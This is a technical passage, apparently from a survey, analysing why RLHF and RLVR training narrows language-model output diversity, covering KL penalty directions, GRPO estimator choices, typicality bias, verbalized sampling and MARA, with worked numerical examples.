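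DPO therefore has the same target distribution, $p$, as RLHF, as long as the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators and the pairs cover the possible answers. But its loss measures distance from $p$ differently, averaging over a fixed set of pairs, whereas reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers. Both have the same optimum if the model can represent $p$. Otherwise, the derivation does not imply that the policy with the lowest DPO loss also has the smallest reverse KL, so it does not support the common description of DPO as reverse-KL minimisation.

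### Right-or-wrong rewards

Let $s$ be the reference model's accuracy. With the 0/1 rewards of RLVR, the target gives wrong answers a total share of

$$\frac{1-s}{1-s+s\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

which vanishes as $\beta$ falls to 0. Every correct answer gets the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, so the correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and in the limit each has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/s$. This is the reference model with its wrong answers removed, the target that Kruszewski and colleagues choose explicitly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe a similar target for a dialogue system that must never swear.

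Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer A half of the time, a correct answer B 40% of the time and another correct answer C 10% of the time:

| | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Target, $\beta = 1$ | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Target, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Target, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00005 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Limit as $\beta \to 0$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

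At $\beta = 0$ exactly, the objective is the probability of a correct answer. The policies $(0, 0.8, 0.2)$, $(0, 1, 0)$, and $(0, 0, 1)$ all score 1, so the objective no longer ranks any of them above the others.

The change at $\beta = 0$ is less abrupt than it looks. By the identity above, a policy's score is $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ below the best possible. A policy that always answers B has a reverse KL of $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ to the limiting target, so at $\beta = 0.001$ it scores only about 0.0002 below the optimum. The optimum is still unique, but a difference that small could easily be lost in the noise of sampled rewards.

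### Three places for a divergence

Papers on diversity collapse put divergences in three different places, and reversing the direction has a different effect in each.

| Place | Usual form | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty towards the reference model | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Changes the target |
| Distance to the target | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, p)$ | Keeps the target, but changes the best imperfect fit |
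| Loss of supervised training | $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | Requires the demonstrator's probabilities for the model's answers |

The last of these changes is possible when the demonstrator is another model, but not when it is a crowd of human writers.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that the penalty and the distance to the target are different divergences. The mode-seeking results from variational inference concern the distance to the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes to reverse that distance, whereas *The Choice of Divergence* is about the penalty.

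The penalty also works against collapse. Without it, the objective contains only the reward, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, or on one answer if there is a single best. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and argue that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. They credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. The reverse KL penalty is therefore the only term in the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's variety.

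### A forward-KL penalty

Reversing the penalty gives the objective

$$J_{\text{fwd}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Only two parts of this depend on the policy, $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$ and $\beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \pi(y)$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same number $\Lambda$ for every answer:

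$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \Lambda \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues derive this target and show that exactly one value of $\Lambda$, above the highest reward, makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The derivation assumes that the reference model gives some probability to an answer with the highest reward.) The exponential has gone. In the example with answers A, B and C, the two penalties lead to these shares for the wrong answer:

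| $\beta$ | Penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | below $10^{-43}$ | 0.005 |

With either penalty, B stays four times as probable as C, because both formulas preserve the reference ratio between answers with equal rewards. In this example, the forward-KL penalty keeps probability on the wrong answer without making C, the rarer correct answer, more likely.

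A forward-KL penalty does not turn training into forward-KL minimisation. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi)$ for a fixed target $h$ means maximising its negative, whose derivative at each answer is $h(y)/\pi(y)$, up to scaling and a constant. The derivative of $J_{\text{fwd}}$ is $r(y) + \beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $h$ gives an expression that contains $r(y)\,\pi(y)$, so the target changes whenever the policy does. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed $h$ works unless the reward is constant. The same comparison rules out a reverse KL to a fixed target, because its derivative contains $\log \pi(y)$.

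"Switching to forward KL" can therefore mean either reversing the penalty, which replaces $p$ with $p_{\text{fwd}}$, or keeping $p$ as the target and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, which has the same gradient as supervised training on samples from $p$. The argument's corollary, that forward KL to the same target would prevent the loss of diversity, concerns only the second change.

### What GRPO implementations compute

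Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so training code estimates the penalty from samples. Most code uses one of three estimators from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. For an answer $y$ from the policy they are

$$k_1 = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 \left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

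Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Many developers like $k_3$ because it usually varies less from sample to sample and is never negative. But training uses the penalty's gradient, and a correct value does not guarantee a correct gradient. A change in the policy alters both the estimator's value for a given answer and how often that answer comes up:

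$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi]$$

Adding the estimator to the loss and differentiating it gives only the first term, while subtracting the estimator from the reward gives only the second.

An example with two possible answers shows the consequences. The reference model assigns them probabilities $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the policy assigns them $(0.9, 0.1)$. The last column is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of the first answer. A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

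| Estimator and position | Average gradient | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.20 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | $\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.20 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | 0.40 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | −0.20 |

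According to *SeRL* (2025), the older RLHF recipe with PPO puts $k_1$ in the reward, as do two simpler algorithms, RLOO and Reinforce++. Premise 1 holds as derived for all three. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, moved the penalty into the loss to keep the comparison of rewards within a group simple. It used $k_3$ with $\beta = 0.04$, and many later implementations copied it.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this version follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the opposite direction to the GRPO paper's formula. They consider it a bug. In a toy problem with 100 possible answers, a policy they trained this way converged to $p_{\text{fwd}}$, not to $p$. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse under GRPO to reverse-KL minimisation, but the standard GRPO penalty does not produce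 a reverse-KL gradient.

The inconsistent names hide this:

| Authors | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos | "KL" | "reverse KL" |
| Vojnovic and Yun | "direct KL" | "reverse KL" |
| Shah and colleagues | "reverse KL" | "forward KL" |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | "reverse KL" | "forward KL" |

When Tang and Munos write that the common GRPO penalty minimises a reverse KL, they mean the mass-covering direction.

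In practice, the penalty may still cover the reference model poorly, because the samples come from the policy. If the policy in the two-answer example gives the second answer only 1% of the time, about half of all groups of 64 answers will not contain it, and those groups will barely move the policy back toward the reference model. GRPO also applies $k_3$ to each token separately. On average this is a forward KL over the next token, but only after openings that the policy generates. Once the policy stops starting answers in a certain way, the penalty no longer depends on how the reference model would have continued them. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

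GRPO also changes the reward term. It divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which shifts the optimum; subtracting the group's average does not. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive the policy at which GRPO stops changing, ignoring the clipping rule that limits the size of each update. In their formula, with 0/1 rewards, large groups and a current accuracy of $q$, dividing by the standard deviation widens the reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The gap is 2 at an accuracy of 50% and about 10 at 99%, and a larger gap acts like a smaller $\beta$. Vojnovic and Yun find that developers would have to both correct the penalty and stop dividing by the standard deviation to recover the RLHF target.

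The choice of estimator matters less when a model stays close to the reference model, because the two directions of KL are almost equal there. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the correct gradient and the $k_3$ version gave a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate a much larger one, which it did not resemble at first, the $k_3$ version did little to reduce the intended KL.

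In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, placing $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$ they tried. The negative sign in the table above suggests that this happened because the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model. Training with $k_1$ in the loss was often unstable. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, but $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. For the 7-billion-parameter model at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data.

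Entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, stayed lower with $k_1$ in the reward, the version with the correct reverse-KL gradient, than with $k_3$ in the loss. This fits the usual view of the two directions of KL, but the result comes from one model, and the two versions differ in their targets as well as their gradients.

Several simple changes give the correct gradient when the samples come fresh from the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that adding the estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ the reverse KL, supplies the missing term by multiplying $k_3$ by a ratio that equals 1 but has a non-zero gradient. Much large-scale training uses samples from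 an older copy of the policy, and Shah and colleagues find that none of the four set-ups they tested has the right gradient in that case.

### Training without the penalty

According to Lambert, a KL penalty towards a reference model is still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Many RLVR recipes leave it out. Shah and colleagues cite the developers of DAPO, an open training system from 2025, who argue that removing the penalty lets the policy explore further and saves memory. Shah and colleagues also report that the training library Prime-RL seems to have deleted its KL term. In their test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a penalty did best.

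Removing the penalty can also destabilize training. When Shah and colleagues trained on samples from much older copies of the policy, a penalty prevented instabilities. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in models trained from scratch, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of an answer, and its error rate rose during training. The penalty in that paper penalized the policy for moving away from a recent copy of itself, since there was no separate reference model.

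Premise 1 fails when RLVR drops the KL penalty, because the derivation divides by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the objective is just accuracy, with no reference model or KL divergence, so every mixture of correct answers is optimal. If such a policy converges to one kind of solution, the cause must be the starting model, the update rule or chance.

Clipping and penalties towards recent copies of the policy limit how fast it changes, but they do not tie it to a fixed model. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round. For the RLHF objective, if each round reached its optimum and the reward stayed the same, the first round would end at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ and the second at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$, up to normalisation. The target after $n$ rounds is the same as for a single round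 with a penalty of $\beta/n$.

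## How narrow the target distribution is

In the final version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that, contrary to Premise 2, the target distribution is often not diverse, because under common settings it tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. Their standard for diversity is demanding, since they count a target as multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

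### Comparing two answers under the target

The target is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z$ that nobody can compute. The constant cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\log \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The first term is the reference model's own preference between the two answers. The second is the difference in reward, magnified by $1/\beta$.

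If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, their relative probability in the target depends exponentially on the difference between their rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer $e^{100}$ times as likely, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. If a reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally good poems slightly lower, that poem effectively disappears from the target. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$ does not help, because the target is then proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, which is also exponential in the reward.

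If the two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero and they keep their reference ratio at every $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with 100 possible answers. One correct mode was 15 times as likely as another under both the reference model and the trained policy.

When the rarer answer has the higher reward, exactly one value of $\beta$ makes the two equally likely:

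$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In another toy problem, the two modes had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. By the formula, the modes are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$. As predicted, the trained policy preferred the mode with the higher reference probability at $\beta = 0.15$ and the one with the higher reward at $\beta = 0.10$.

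Lowering $\beta$ can therefore make the target more varied at first and then less varied. For example, suppose three answers have reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rewards of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The last column gives the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

| | Reward 0.80 | Reward 0.85 | Reward 0.90 | Effective number of answers |
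|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Target, $\beta = 1$ | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| Target, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Target, $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Target, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.1 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is more even than the reference model, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it is almost uniform. At $\beta = 0.01$ the third answer has 98% of the probability. The objective, the rewards and the direction of the KL are the same in every row.

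The helpful range of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. It also depends on the rarer answers having higher rewards. If the more common answers had the higher rewards, every reduction in $\beta$ would make the target narrower.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be very small. At $\beta = 0.01$ in the table, the optimum produces the reference model's most likely answer only about once in 3,700 samples.

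The same calculation works for whole modes. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are two clusters of answers, then

$$\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M_2)} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid M_1\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid M_2\right]}$$

When $\beta$ is small, the highest-scoring answers in each cluster dominate these averages. If the reward model scores the best rhymed poem slightly above the best free-verse poem, rhymed poems can make up nearly all of the target distribution, even if the two kinds are equally good on average.

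All of this describes the end point of training, but a policy may stop well short of a target as extreme as the one at $\beta = 0.001$. Developers therefore can't predict how narrow their finished model will be from the narrowness of the target alone.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Reward gaps between equally good answers may also be systematic. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on findings from psychology that people like what they have met before, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. In their model, the reward is the answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, which they measure by the answer's log-probability under the base model:

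$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

(They also include a noise term, which does not affect the result.) Putting this reward into the formula for the target gives

$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among answers of equal true quality, the target probability is proportional to the reference model's probability raised to a power above 1, which makes common answers more common. With a power of 2, reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This is like sampling at a lower temperature, but applied to whole answers rather than one token at a time.

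An entropy bonus has the opposite effect. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a bonus with weight $\eta$ to the usual KL penalty changes the power on the reference model from 1 to $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$. With both the bonus and the typicality bias, the power is $(\beta+\alpha)/(\beta+\eta)$. Setting $\eta = \alpha$ would therefore cancel the typicality bias exactly, but it would also weaken the influence of true quality, which would be divided by $\beta+\eta$ instead of $\beta$.

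To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 when they measured familiarity using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

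Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model, in which case some of the estimated $\alpha$ reflects a preference for good writing rather than a bias.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to log-likelihoods per token, while the formula for the target uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale. If the training reward has the same scale as in their fit, the power at $\beta = 0.1$ is then about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is used directly. At $\beta = 0.001$ the corrected power is still about 3.9, so the bias could have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

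Typicality bias arises only when the reward comes from human ratings or from a reward model trained on them. A proof checker, for example, does not score familiar proofs higher. The bias is also separate from the effect of averaging raters who disagree, since it would narrow the target even if all raters had identical tastes.

### What a different prompt recovers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

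In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, as measured by how far apart the texts' embeddings were. Human raters also saw a difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they scored pairs of outputs as follows:

| | Direct request | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
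| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. Asking for probabilities as well made more difference for poems and stories than for jokes.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds less benefit from verbalized sampling. It compares the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 89% of the valid answers with verbalized sampling and 92% with the plain request. GPT-4o covered 78% and 93%, respectively. Much of the difference came from putting the verbalized-sampling instruction in the system prompt, since the plain request also did worse there for both models.

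Zhang and colleagues also followed the open 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models through their training stages. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, this fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's diversity. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at around 30% throughout, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's. The tuned model could therefore still write a much wider range of poems than it did when asked directly for a poem.

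These scores also limit how much of the loss of diversity typicality bias can explain, because about 70% of the drop under direct requests had happened by the end of SFT, before the model had trained on any preference pairs.

Verbalized sampling also does not restore the base model's distribution over answers to the original prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged ten replies, the stated probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. But stating a distribution is a different task from sampling from it, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) is about this gap. In one of its correction prompts, a model is told that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and asked to match the intended distribution instead.

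### Changing the reward to widen the target

If the target is too narrow, developers can change it through the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It uses a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as a good answer, and an anchor $z$, which is the good answer with the highest reference probability. Answers below the threshold keep their reward. Every answer at or above it gets

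$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Rarer answers get larger bonuses. In the target, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ cancels, so every good answer has the same probability. For example, if two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 and each has a reward of 1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ MARA raises the second answer's reward to $1 + 0.1 \ln 4 \approx 1.14$, and the target changes from a four-to-one split to an even one. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of sampled answers, so it adds only a couple of lines to existing training code.

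Making all good answers equally likely has two drawbacks. MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so an excellent answer is no more likely than an adequate one. It also equalizes probability across individual answers rather than kinds of answer, so if 1,000 wordings of one idea and ten wordings of another all pass the threshold, the target gives the first idea 99% of the probability.

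GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with a learned reward model. They then generated ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with another reward model. "Distinct answers" is an estimate of how many of the ten are meaningfully different.

| | Test reward | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
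|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Both versions of MARA had higher test rewards and more varied wording than GRPO and RLOO. But semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, fell in every trained model and was lowest in the reverse-KL version of MARA. The gains in distinct answers are also uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, which is larger than the reverse-KL version's lead over GRPO.

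This experiment is a weak test of whether MARA prevents collapse, because ordinary GRPO caused little collapse. It left the number of distinct answers almost unchanged and made the wording more varied than before training.

Their drug-design experiments had a similar outcome. On one task, MARA raised the average number of unique high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 for the same number of reward evaluations. A measure of how many structurally different groups the molecules formed was 67 with the standard algorithm and 59 with MARA, a difference within the variation between runs. One would expect this from a method that evens out individual answers.

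### The filtered base model as a target

Kruszewski and colleagues, who attribute the loss of diversity in RLVR to the divergence, defend the target. They point out that the base model with its wrong answers removed is closer to the original base model than any other distribution that is always correct.

Both groups accept the same formula but disagree about what a diverse target should look like. If the base model gives one correct proof 99 times as often as another, so does the target. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because a good answer remains rare, while Kruszewski and colleagues count it as a success because the target keeps every correct answer the base model could give.

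Kruszewski and colleagues have the better argument on whether this target makes a model less varied than it was before tuning. Keeping the reference ratio explains why RLVR fails to make rare correct answers more common relative to frequent ones, but not why they become rarer.

Some measures of diversity can fall even when only wrong answers disappear. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, removing the wrong answer A lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.50, although B and C both become more likely.

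A narrow target also cannot explain why pass@k sometimes drops below the reference model's. With 0/1 rewards, the target is more accurate than the reference model on every problem that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the reference model solves a problem 2% of the time, the target solves it 5% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Because the target is more accurate on each of these problems, its pass@k is also higher for every $k$. A policy whose pass@k is below the reference model's is therefore not matching its target.

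### Choosing between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the right target is easy to work out. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. The model received a reward of 1 for giving either number in the required format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds.

Most runs reached nearly the full reward. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of them also collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still used the correct format.

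The reference ratio explains why the ordinary runs did not end at an even split, but not why they collapsed. All valid answers have the same reward, so at every $\beta$ the target has the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the base model's correctly formatted answers. The target would be 99% 1s only if 99% of those answers were 1s, and GX-Chen and colleagues report only that the base model is more likely to produce 1 than 2. Even a ratio that high could not explain the runs that settled on 2, because the target would still contain more 1s than 2s.

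MARA's success shows that changing the reward can preserve variety, but not that the original target caused its loss. A bonus for the rarer number would also counteract the loss if the original target was varied enough and training drifted away from it.

As with answers B and C earlier, such drift would cost the policy very little. Suppose the base model gives 1 twice as often as 2. A policy that always answers 1 has a reverse KL of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ to the target once formatting errors are negligible, and one that always answers 2 has a reverse KL of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives the loss in the training objective, where the maximum reward is 1:

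| | Always 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.001$ | 0.0004 | 0.0011 |
| $\beta = 0.03$ | 0.012 | 0.033 |

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across reinforcement learning, policies often settle on a few outcomes even when many others earn the same or nearly the same reward. Dymetman found the same collapse in a toy language model that could represent its target exactly. The model collapsed when he trained it from the reference at a small $\beta$, even with exact rather than sampled gradients. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, even though the target was the same.

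## Whether flexible models still drop modes during training

GX-Chen and colleagues show how much premise 3 depends on the approximating family. They fit the same kind of target with a single Gaussian and with a free categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for every point. The Gaussian fits differ between the two KLs in the usual way, but the categorical distribution can come close to the whole target under either KL.

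For a single prompt, a language model is closer to the categorical distribution than to one of Minka's restricted families, so reaching the reverse KL optimum doesn't require dropping a mode. But training may lose modes along the way and stop before recovering them.

### One training step without a penalty

Suppose a model has two correct answers to a problem, a and b, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and gives a wrong answer the other 0.6 of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model stores a score $z_y$ for each answer and turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(y) = e^{z_y} / \sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$. The average reward $J$ is 0.4, and its derivative with respect to each score is

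$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

An exact gradient step of size 1 has this effect:

| | a (correct) | b (correct) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Reward minus average | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Change in score | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Probability after | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 |

Both correct answers earn the same reward and become more likely, but the ratio of a's probability to b's rises from 3 to $3e^{0.12} \approx 3.4$. This happens because the derivative contains the factor $\pi(y)$, so the score of a common answer moves faster.

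With many very small steps, the effect compounds. The scores of a and b always rise in proportion to their probabilities, so $e^{-z_b} - e^{-z_a}$ stays constant, as does the sum of the three scores. Together these two facts determine the ratio at each level of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Ratio of a to b | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 0.10 |
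| 99% | 24 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 74 | 0.013 |

At first, b gains probability as the wrong answer becomes less likely. Later it loses more probability to a than it gains from the wrong answer, and by the time accuracy reaches 99%, b is less than half as likely as before training. The objective contains no KL divergence, and the calculation has no sampling noise.

A natural-gradient step avoids the problem by limiting how far the probabilities move, whereas an ordinary step limits how far the scores move. For a softmax, the natural-gradient step cancels the factor $\pi(y)$. The scores then change by 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4. The new probabilities are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36, and the ratio of a to b is still exactly 3. Repeated steps lead to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed. Both methods start from the same model and maximise the same average reward, so the update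 rule causes the narrowing, rather than the optimum.

Adding the usual reverse-KL penalty gives the objective a single optimum, where the ratio is 3 again, but the pull towards it can be weak. For the model at 99% accuracy in the table, with a penalty towards the starting model of $\beta = 0.01$, the reward widens the gap between the scores of a and b by 0.0091 per unit of step size, while the penalty narrows it by only 0.0021. The ratio keeps growing until wrong answers are rare enough for the penalty to outweigh the reward, and then it starts to fall back towards 3. This fits Dymetman's toy model, which collapsed at a small $\beta$ even with exact gradients.

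The numbers would differ in a real language model. All answers share the same weights, so training on one proof can also make a similar proof more likely, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient. The example shows only that training can treat equally rewarded answers differently.

### Answers that training never samples

In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples. If ten sampled answers contain a three times, b once and the wrong answer six times, the update is the same as the exact step above. But about 35% of batches of ten contain no b. If a batch contains a three times and the wrong answer seven times, the score of b does not change, and the ratio of a to b rises from 3 to 3.7.

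*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer process. In its analysis of GRPO, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so each increase in the gap speeds up the next. The paper compares this to Pólya's urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour.

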